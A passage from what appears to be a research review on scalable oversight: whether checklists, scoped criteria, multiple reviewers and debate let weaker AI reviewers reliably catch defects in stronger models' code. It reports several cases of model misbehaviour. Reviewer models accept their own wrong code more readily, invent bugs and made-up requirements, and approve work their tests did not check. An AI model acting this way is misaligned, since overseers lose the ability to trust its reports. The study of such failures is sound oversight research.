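| Experts, repairing | 56.7% | 90.0% | 33.3 | 77% |
| GPT-3.5, judging | 6.1% | 22.4% | 16.3 | 17% |
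| GPT-4, judging | 10.2% | 42.9% | 32.7 | 36% |

Non-experts with the split did slightly better than experts without it, even though the split didn't reveal the bug. But experts gained just as many points from it, so the gap did not narrow. Non-experts had the larger relative gain, since their success rate doubled, but the split removed about three quarters of experts' failures and only half of non-experts'. The remaining failures matter most when deciding whether a reviewer is adequate, and non-experts still failed on more than a third of the programs.

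The models' results fit the sceptic's prediction better. GPT-3.5's score rose 3.7-fold and GPT-4's 4.2-fold, so the gap between them widened from 4 points to 20. The low scores suggest that Wen and colleagues tested the models only on faulty programs, since random guessing on a mix of correct and faulty programs would give about 50%. If so, the scores measure only how many faulty programs each model caught, and the split might have raised them by making both models reject more programs of any kind. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 49 programs, of which GPT-3.5 would have caught 3 without the split and 11 with it.

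The human result has limits too. People knew that every program was faulty, so they never had to decide whether to accept one. The non-experts were not beginners, since they could solve problems of medium difficulty. The help also came from a model as capable as the author, and it was hard to produce. People who chose the more helpful of two splits without trying them were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time after seeing examples. So an expert who writes a procedure for weaker reviewers may misjudge whether it will help them.

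### From people to models

Most experiments that compare procedures used people, who have some limits that models don't, such as fatigue. In Baum's experiment, developers spent 30 minutes on the first large change and found 3.7 defects on average, but spent 21 minutes on the second and found 3.0. If procedures help people partly by keeping them working when they would rather stop, models will not get that part of the benefit, and human results will overstate how much models gain. But fatigue also makes long procedures look worse than they would be for models. Wurzel Gonçalves's guided checklist took people an extra half hour and annoyed them, whereas annoyance wouldn't stop a model from answering a hundred questions about every function.

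The low cost of repetition strengthens the case for procedures. Companies can seldom afford to have several people read the same code with different instructions, but they can run a cheap model many times, asking one question each time. This should make it almost certain that at least one run covers the right question, although runs can still repeat the same mistakes and false alarms can still accumulate. Human results may therefore understate how much a procedure can improve coverage, but they are weak evidence about how many sound patches a model will reject.

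Differences in memory probably weaken the inference from human reviewers to models. A model can see an entire change at once, so it doesn't need to remember the previous file, though it may still fail to connect two distant lines. A procedure that helps people by reducing what they have to remember may therefore help a model less. It could even do harm if it shows the model only one function at a time, because the model could otherwise see the whole change.

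Models' shared training weakens the inference further, especially for teams. The calculations in favour of dividing the work assume that readers make mistakes independently, which is more plausible for two inspectors with different careers than for models that learned from much of the same text. Results from human teams therefore overstate what several models can achieve.

Procedures could also help models more than people because of what models learn in training. A developer who approves MD5 may never have learned that it is weak. A small model has probably seen that fact many times and may only fail to apply it to the line under review. If so, a specific question could be enough. None of these experiments measured how often weak models fail to apply facts they know. GPT-3.5's results are not encouraging, since it still missed more than three quarters of the faulty programs after GPT-4 had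 split them up, but splitting up a program is different from asking a specific question about it.

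## Do checklists and scoped criteria make model reviewers more accurate or only stricter?

Each question on a checklist gives a model another chance to flag a problem that isn't there. A checklist could therefore raise the model's catch rate just by making it stricter, as unchecked notes seem to have done in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

### How a model works through a checklist

People can write the checklist items, as physicians did for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) turns people's feedback on AI-written clinical notes into 25 questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) derives the items from the user's instruction and gives each a weight out of 100. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) has a model split a broad criterion into narrower ones and keep only those that are concrete,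 unambiguous, specific to the task and answerable with yes or no.

The reviewer model may then see one criterion at a time. The prompt in *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instructs it to ignore other weaknesses in the work and to count partial satisfaction as failure. That last rule sets a threshold that a small change of wording can move. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a strict instruction that counts anything implicit or ambiguous as a no, and a flexible one that accepts paraphrases. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes a model that checked papers against a conference's checklist. Its developers expected complaints about strictness and added the instruction "use 0 score sparingly", but users still found it too strict.

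The score also depends on how the answers are combined. In HealthBench, each criterion carries points, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) works out how splitting a criterion and dividing its points affects the score. Suppose "checks the type and the range" is worth 10 points. A function that checks only the range earns nothing, but it earns 5 if the criterion is split into two worth 5 points each. If the criterion is "checks the type or the range", the same split lowers the function's score from 10 to 5. In both cases the score changes even though the function and the judge's opinion of it stay the same. If a patch must instead satisfy every item on a list, adding items can lead to more rejections but never fewer.

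*Check Your Work* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to train models on tasks where no program can verify the answer. Each prompt gets its own checklist, and a model checks a pool of candidate answers against it. DIVA (discriminative variance weighting) gives more weight to items that separate good candidates from bad ones, so that trivial or redundant items don't dilute the score.

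A simple version of the idea, which may differ from DIVA in detail, weights each item by the variance of its answers. If a share $p$ of the candidates satisfies an item, the variance is $p(1-p)$. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the sensor function `mean_reading`:

| Item | A | B | C | D | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips readings of −1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Keeps the fraction | yes | yes | no | no | 0.25 |
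| Returns −1 if every sensor failed | yes | no | no | no | 0.19 |
| Stays within the array | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Only the two middle items count. Attempt A gets full marks, B gets 57%, and C and D get zero. The ranking is right, since A is the best of the four. But all four attempts read past the end of the array, and the weighting has removed the one item that would catch this. That does little harm in training, where the scores are only used to compare attempts. A reviewer deciding whether to accept A needs fixed weights, and any serious failure should be enough to reject it.

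### Better-liked answers and detected errors

Cook and colleagues report an 11.8% improvement in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On that benchmark, a model judge compares each answer with one from a reference model, as a stand-in for human preferences. An answer can win because it covers everything the user asked for, even if one of its facts is wrong. Cook and colleagues also found that a model revised its answers better with its own checklist results than with free-form self-criticism. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports gains in following instructions. None of these results shows that a checklist helps a reviewer find errors.

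OpenAI's researchers had to separate accuracy from strictness when they trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They thought that people's preferences between critiques might overstate a critic's performance, because preferences depend partly on style. So they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one, which let them check whether a critique mentioned it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

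CriticGPT also made many more false complaints than people did. The chance of catching a bug rose with the number of claims in a critique, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. To make this tradeoff adjustable, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques and scored each with a model trained to predict human ratings, adding a bonus for every passage the critique complained about. A larger bonus led to longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more false ones.

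Adjusting the bonus only trades missed bugs for false complaints, or the reverse. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its complaints, and these teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone while catching about as many. CriticGPT came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so it wasn't clearly a weak reviewer. The contractors probably were weak reviewers on some tasks, since they sometimes didn't know a library well enough.

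### Separating strictness from discrimination

To tell a better reviewer from one that is only stricter, suppose that a reviewer gives every patch a suspicion score and rejects those that score above a threshold $t$. The scores of sound patches follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Those of defective patches follow the same curve shifted up by $d$. If $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the standard bell curve below $x$, the catch rate and over-rejection are

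$$c = \Phi(d - t), \qquad o = \Phi(-t).$$

| | $d$ | $t$ | Catch rate | Over-rejection | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.5 | 1 | 31% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Strict | 0.5 | −0.5 | 84% | 69% | 0.15 |
| Better discrimination | 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |

In the first three rows, only the threshold changes, and the rejection rates for defective and sound patches rise together. The last reviewer catches as many defective patches as the strict one but rejects far fewer sound ones, because its curves for the two kinds of patch overlap less.

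The last column is Youden's $J$, which the statistician William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. It is the catch rate minus over-rejection:

$$J = c - o.$$

Random rejection gives a $J$ of 0 on average, and a perfect reviewer has a $J$ of 1. Guo and colleagues gave unchecked notes to six weak reviewers, whose $J$ values ranged from −0.05 to 0.10.

$J$ still depends somewhat on the threshold, as the first three rows show. A reviewer with good discrimination can have a low $J$ because it is far too strict or far too lenient. It therefore helps to estimate the separation too, which from the two equations is $d = \Phi^{-1}(c) - \Phi^{-1}(o)$. This estimate is only as accurate as the bell-curve assumption, but it can show whether a change in threshold alone could explain a result.

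### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, asked three models whether short Python programs met their written requirements. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, GPT-4o was shown only correct programs, and it accepted 52% of them with the first prompt, 22% with the second and 11% with the third. They concluded that more elaborate prompts make verdicts worse.

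Two other prompts mostly had the opposite effect, raising acceptance in 14 of 18 comparisons with the verdict-only prompt. With one, the model listed what the requirement demanded and then checked the code against each item, which amounts to writing and answering its own checklist. With the other, it described the required behaviour and the actual behaviour separately and compared them. But a reviewer that accepts everything would score 100% in this experiment, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of prompt changed anything except the threshold for accepting code.

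The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), is more informative. It paired every correct program with a buggy version and tested five models. The table gives the results on HumanEval's 164 pairs, with $J$ and $d$ calculated from the reported error rates.

| | Verdict only: catch / over-rejection | $J$ | $d$ | With explanation and fix: catch / over-rejection | $J$ | $d$ |
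|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% / 26% | 0.71 | 2.6 | 100% / 73% | 0.27 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% / 26% | 0.71 | 2.6 | 99% / 36% | 0.63 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% / 26% | 0.66 | 2.0 | 95% / 34% | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% / 36% | 0.57 | 1.9 | 95% / 49% | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% / 57% | 0.26 | 0.8 | 94% / 84% | 0.10 | 0.5 |

$J$ falls for every model, but $d$ changes little, and not always in the same direction, so the longer prompt seems mainly to have made the models stricter. This is probably true of GPT-4o too, although its new $d$ can't be calculated because it caught every buggy program. If $d$ had stayed at 2.6, we would expect the new threshold to let through about 0.1 buggy programs out of 164, which is consistent with the actual count of zero. The change was still a bad one in practice, since GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct programs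 and caught only 4 more buggy ones.

The order of the steps may explain part of this. In the longest prompt, the model gives its verdict first and has to explain and repair the code only if the verdict is no. The explanation therefore comes too late to inform the verdict, and the model can do the rest of the requested work only if it rejects the code. Jin and Chen classed 48% of 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections as broad claims of faulty logic, often with no example to support them. Another 14% relied on a requirement the models had made up. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's "fix" against tests to filter out such cases.

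Neither experiment concerns weak reviewers in particular. The correct programs were the benchmarks' reference solutions, and the bugs were planted or already known. Most of the models are now old.

### Evidence before the verdict

In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), Ugare and Chandra of Meta tested a template that requires a model reviewer to write out its evidence before giving a verdict. The reviewer had to decide whether two patches for the same issue would produce the same test results. It could search the repository and read the tests but not run them. The template required it to describe what each patch changes, trace each test through both patches and predict whether the test would pass. If it thought the results would differ, it had to name a test that shows the difference.

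One pair of patches was meant to fix how Django prints two-digit years before the year 1000:

```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]      # first patch
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)         # second patch
```

Without the template, the model assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked for the definition and found that this file has its own `format`, which takes a date and fails on a number, so the first patch crashes. The reviewer of `set_doses` also went wrong by relying on a false belief about what a line does. A template can correct such a belief if it makes the reviewer look for the relevant fact and that fact is available.

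On 170 pairs that Ugare and Chandra chose to be difficult, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer errors of both kinds when it used the template. It recognised 83% of the differing pairs with the template and 79% without. It wrongly called 7% of the equivalent pairs different, down from 22%. If we treat a difference as the defect, $J$ rises from 0.57 to 0.76 and $d$ from about 1.6 to 2.4. Moving the decision threshold alone would have made one of the two errors worse. With the template, the model took 28 steps per case instead of 10.

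Models also compared 200 patches by Gemini 3 Pro with the project's official solutions. Sonnet 4.5, the smaller of two Claude models, was right 84.5% of the time when it explored the code freely and 91.5% with the template. Opus 4.5 went from 87% to 93%. The weaker model with the template did better than the stronger one without it, but a 4.5-point difference on 200 cases could be chance. The template also narrowed the gap between the two models from 2.5 points to 1.5, a change too small to mean much.

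An ordinary reviewer has no official solution to compare with, so these scores overstate what the template would achieve in normal review. Gemini 3 Pro was also not clearly more capable than the reviewers. Even with the template, Ugare and Chandra found errors like those the sceptics cite: Opus 4.5 sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed from its name when the source code was unavailable, or noticed a difference and dismissed it as irrelevant.

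### Several criteria instead of one

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested narrower criteria on a different task, picking the better of two attempts at the same job. Being stricter doesn't improve a reviewer's results on this task, because scoring everything lower leaves the order unchanged.

The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and the attempts came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks for agents. The researchers split correctness into three criteria: whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether the final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. The reviewer ranked the successful attempt above the failed one in 75.2% to 76.4% of pairs with a single criterion, and in 78.3% with all three. In the bell-curve model, $d$ is about 1.0 with the best single criterion and 1.1 with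 all three.

This gain in discrimination is real but small, and some of it may come just from averaging three judgements. Repeating the same judgement 16 times raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, asking only whether the attempt is correct.

Finer-grained scoring helped about as much. In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. In one attempt, the agent ran the original query for the full five minutes and compared the outputs, while in the other it never checked its output against the real database. Gemini detected this difference but described it as slight. When it scored the attempts from 1 to 5, they tied in 88 of 100 trials. Kwok and colleagues then used a 20-step scale and averaged the steps, weighted by the probability Gemini assigned to each. With this method, the correct attempt scored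 higher in 77 of 100 trials.

This experiment does involve a weak reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash used all of these devices together to choose among five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, a much stronger model. GPT-5.5's success rate was 83.1% without selection, and Gemini's choices raised it to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, so Gemini captured just over a third of the possible gain. The percentages fit a benchmark of 89 tasks, so the improvement would be about three tasks. Selecting an attempt is also easier than deciding whether to accept or reject one, because a selector can compare several attempts and never has to decide that all of them are wrong.

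### Ten models as reviewers

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) studied what happens when nobody checks an agent's work, and then whether another model could check it. They built 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. An agent receives each request in a fresh conversation and starts from the code left after the previous request. Hidden tests grade the agent's work on every request, but the agent never learns the result. A chain is complete if the final code passes all the tests.

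Ten models from 2026 completed 51% of the chains of requests on average, though they completed 66% to 84% of the individual requests. The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed. When those tests missed a mistake, later requests built on it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when nothing they built on was broken, and on 61% when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Part of this drop occurs because difficult requests tend to come together. But the same requests failed 9 to 19 points less often when agents started from the human developers' code. Agent-written code that passed the hidden tests was almost as good a starting point as human code.

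A reliable reviewer would therefore be valuable. When an agent was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair its work, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. Cuadron and Gupta also measured how over-rejection affects completion. On 100 chains that GPT-5.6 worked through in one continuous conversation, completion was 44% without a supervisor and 60% with one that flagged exactly the failed requests. It was 58% when the supervisor also rejected one in ten correct submissions, and 47% when it rejected one in two.

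For the review experiment, Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then judged all 2,180 implementations, giving 21,800 reviews. The reviewer worked in a fresh container with the finished code but without the hidden tests, and didn't know which model had written the code. It could make up to 60 model calls, write tests and run them for up to 45 minutes in total, and then had to accept, reject or abstain.

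| | Chains completed as author | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 | 50.3% | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 |
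| GPT-5.6 | 45.2% | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 |

Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, while the three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Cuadron and Gupta calculate $J$ as the share of wrong work rejected plus the share of correct work accepted, minus 1, so a review without a decision lowers the score. No model scored above 0.15. If 30% of incoming patches were defective, about 26% of those accepted by the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, would still be defective. The strict models would also make poor supervisors, since they reject correct work about as often as the worst supervisor in the false-alarm trial and still miss 40% to 55% of the wrong work.

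The lenient models' rare rejections are more informative than their low $J$ suggests. Fable 5 rejected wrong work roughly five times as often as correct work, so a rejection from it would be a good reason to recheck the work. GPT-6 Astra rejected both at nearly the same rate, so its rejections are almost no evidence of an error.

The three GPT models were much more lenient with their own code, even though nobody told them it was theirs. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models', and they also rejected less of their own correct code. Since they accepted more of both, familiarity with the code seems to have affected how readily they accepted it more than how well they distinguished correct code from wrong code.

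The reviewers did poorly even though they could run code. In 94% to 98% of reviews they wrote tests that ran and exercised the implementation, but these tests failed the wrong version and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of cases. This is a serious problem for the view that weak reviewers need checks they can run, if they also have to devise the checks. However, the task was hard, because every wrong implementation contained an error its author had missed. The experiment also compared reviewers, not review procedures, so it doesn't show how much a template like Ugare and Chandra's would have helped.

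The bottom row comes closest to testing a weak reviewer. Opus 4.8 completed the fewest chains, so by that measure the nine other authors it reviewed were all more capable. Its $J$ was 0.03. Opus 5.5 reviewed nine other authors that were all less capable by the same measure, and it still accepted more than three quarters of the wrong implementations.

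## Do reviewers with separate roles find different defects?

A second reviewer helps only by finding defects that the first misses. Suppose two reviewers each find 40% of the defects in a document. If their findings are statistically independent, both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the defects, so together they find 64%. If both find the same 30%, together they find only 40 + 40 − 30 = 50%.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still find the same defects more often than chance would predict, because some defects are easier to see than others. If every reviewer finds 70% of the easy half of the defects and 10% of the hard half, each finds 40% overall. Two of them together find 91% of the easy defects and 19% of the hard ones, or 55% in total. Separate roles could improve on this by making different defects easy for different reviewers. If one reviewer finds 70% of the first half and 10% of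 the second, and the other does the reverse, together they find 73%.

| Two reviewers who each find 40% | Found by both | Found by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths | 7% | 73% | 10% |
| Independent | 16% | 64% | 25% |
| Same easy and hard defects | 25% | 55% | 45% |
| 30 points shared | 30% | 50% | 60% |

The last column divides the second column by the third. Researchers call this ratio the Jaccard index and often use it to compare reviewers.

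Adding a second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of sound patches, independently of the other, and one rejection is enough to block a patch, the pair blocks 36% of sound patches.

### Whether perspectives change what people find

Perspective-based reading assumes that a tester, a designer and a user will notice different defects. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) tested this with 30 master's students at Lund University, using the cash-machine and parking-garage documents from the NASA experiment. Ten students took each perspective, with five reading each document.

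The perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects the students found, how quickly they found them, or which ones. In each document the students found 24 defects in total, ten of which were found from all three perspectives. Only three defects in one document and five in the other were found from just one perspective.

Those counts exaggerate the overlap, because a perspective gets credit for a defect if just one of its five readers finds it. The paper's appendix lists who found what, which allows a fairer comparison. In the parking-garage document, an average pair of readers with the same perspective would have found 11.3 of the 30 defects, and an average pair with different perspectives 11.4. So assigning different perspectives gained practically nothing. Independent finds would have given about 12.4. (The list for the cash machine shows no finds for the student who found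 the most defects in that document, so it can't support the same calculation.)

The experiment by Regnell and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference between perspectives. They used simulations to argue that their test would have detected fairly small differences, but they simulated ten readers per perspective on a document, while the real experiment had five. The students also had very little industrial experience, and a professional tester might bring more to the tester's role.

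Regnell and colleagues report a similar result from an earlier experiment at Kaiserslautern, in which reviewers using different perspectives did not differ significantly in their detection rates for five classes of defect. If perspectives don't change which defects people find, the simulated NASA teams may have done better because each member read more carefully.

Scenarios aimed at a class of defect have a somewhat better record. In the student experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, the scenarios' advantage came from the defects they targeted, though Lanubile and Visaggio's replication did not find that advantage. Instructions like "look for missing functions" would plausibly make reviewers' findings differ more than "read as a designer" would, since a designer, a tester and a user all have reasons to object to the same missing function.

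### Programs that fail together

Engineers of safety-critical systems had even more reason to care whether people make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two out of three versions will rarely be wrong at once.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption by having students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar reflections come from a threatening missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all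 27 versions on a million inputs.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight versions failed together. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

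In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 23 versions in each of three languages, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Shape of Code gives the number of inputs on which several versions failed:

| | Expected if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
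| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but their failures coincided even more than the students' in two of the three languages. The nearly identical totals suggest that mostly the same inputs caused failures in every language. One possible cause is the specification, which was the same for every program. Reviewers usually share a specification too, so if it is misleading, changing the reviewer may not help.

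### Models that share mistakes

Models trained by different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, models picking at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Two models with no publicly stated relationship, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong.

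Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A stronger second reviewer may therefore detect more defects but also overlap more with the first reviewer.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but a majority vote doesn't identify which one.

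A review team has an advantage over a vote because it can act on a defect that only one member reports. To benefit, it needs a way to tell real defects from false alarms, such as a test that reproduces the failure. These studies measure agreement on wrong answers, which is only indirect evidence of whether two reviewers overlook the same defect in a program.

### A second review by a different model

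In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured the overlap between reviewers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each. Opus 4.6 and three outside models then reviewed the artefacts in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the outside models.

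In the main comparison, Opus and GPT-5.4 each reviewed every artefact once. Opus found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Their findings overlapped on 35 errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews of each artefact by Opus found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

But a single review by GPT-5.4 also found 64 errors, as many as two reviews by Opus. The mixed pair would also have to beat two GPT-5.4 reviews to show that using different models helps. On the 29 artefacts where that comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to +10 percentage points. So the mixed pair may have beaten two Opus reviews mostly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer than Opus, with at most a modest gain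 from combining different models.

The models still differed somewhat in which errors they found. Two sessions with Opus overlapped by 52% on average, while a session with Opus and one with GPT-5.4 overlapped by 46%. If the models had found errors independently, at their rates in the main comparison, they would have shared only about 24 errors instead of 35. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the total found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Most of the errors that the first two missed were apparently hard for the third too.

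Several features of the design make the 14-point gain uncertain:

- Opus's results varied a lot, from 56 errors in the first run to 37 and 29 in the others. The main comparison used the first run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% and pairs of Opus reviews 30% to 43%.
- A program matched the findings to the planted errors, and naming the right line was enough for a match. Nobody checked its decisions by hand. It also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, although Opus wrote 20 of its 30 first-run reviews in English, so it may have given Opus too little credit.
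- Every artefact contained errors, so the experiment provides no over-rejection rate. Only around 30% of what Opus and GPT-5.4 reported matched a planted error. Some of the rest may have been real defects that nobody had planted.

Song also reanalysed ReaLMistake, a public collection of sound and faulty model answers. Mixed pairs caught only half a percentage point more of the faulty answers than pairs of reviews by one model, which could easily be chance. Mixing raised the catch rate on answers written by one model and lowered it on answers written by another, and false alarms rose and fell with the catch rate in every case. Mixing therefore seems more likely to have changed how strict the reviews were than to have helped different models catch faults the others missed.

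A small security audit in the same paper comes closest to comparing the effect of changing roles with that of changing models. Three models examined two C libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings by one model in two roles overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 15% for two models in the same role. So changing a model's role changed what it reported, though less than switching models did. But nobody checked whether the findings were real, and overlap is also low when reviewers invent different problems.

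### When the second model may rewrite the work

Developers often have one coding agent write a program and another review it. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 medium and hard programming problems, with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex) each reviewing the other's drafts. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It returned a final program, which was graded with hidden tests.

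| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 was the weaker model on these problems, so its reviews of Claude's programs test how a weaker reviewer performs. It fixed 3 of Claude's 10 faulty programs and broke 13 of the 106 working ones. This net loss is still statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but only barely. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working sorted-list method with a heap-based one, and the new program failed.

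Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs worked well, but the results were still slightly worse than when Claude wrote the programs itself. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own programs, it repaired 21 of its 33 failures, only five fewer than Claude did. A second look by the same model can evidently help a lot if the first attempt was hasty. GPT-5.5 took 39 seconds per problem as author and Claude took 86, which fits Xiang and colleagues' suggestion that Claude had already checked its work more thoroughly.

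These results reflect repair as much as detection, because the prompt always asked for a complete program and gave the reviewer no way to abstain when unsure or to report a possible defect without changing the code. Some of the fixes were trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grading software from reading the program. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene, which might prevent many of the 13 broken programs.

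### Proposer, critic and judge

In debate, one of the games that Engels and colleagues studied, models argue before a judge. Debate is meant to let a weak judge, which may be a person, check a specific objection even if the judge couldn't have found it alone. It is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model defends an answer and nobody objects.

Early experiments gave the judge less information than the debaters. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Human non-experts were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Much of this gain may have come from debaters quoting the relevant passage, which would not help a reviewer who already has all the code.

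Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the experiments to mathematics, coding and logic. Debate did better than consultancy on every task, but in this comparison the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, so it often defended a wrong one. A more ambitious plan to have people who couldn't program judge debates about code ended after two pilots. One reason given in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* is that the models could not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

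In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own positions. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. It failed worst when both debaters proposed incorrect programs. In these cases GPT-5-nano, acting as the judge, was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. The judge seems to have assumed that one side of a confident argument must be right.

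Together with Naman Goyal, they then tested a format with one proposer and one critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model writes a solution, and another copy of that model decides whether to agree and explains why. A weaker model from the same family, which sees the whole problem and the solution, judges whether the solution is correct. The tasks were competition programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

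The table shows the judge's macro-F1 score, where 1 is perfect. This score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Task, author → judge | Solution only | With the author's defence | With one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro → 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 → 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
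| Code, Qwen3.5-122B → 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B → 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
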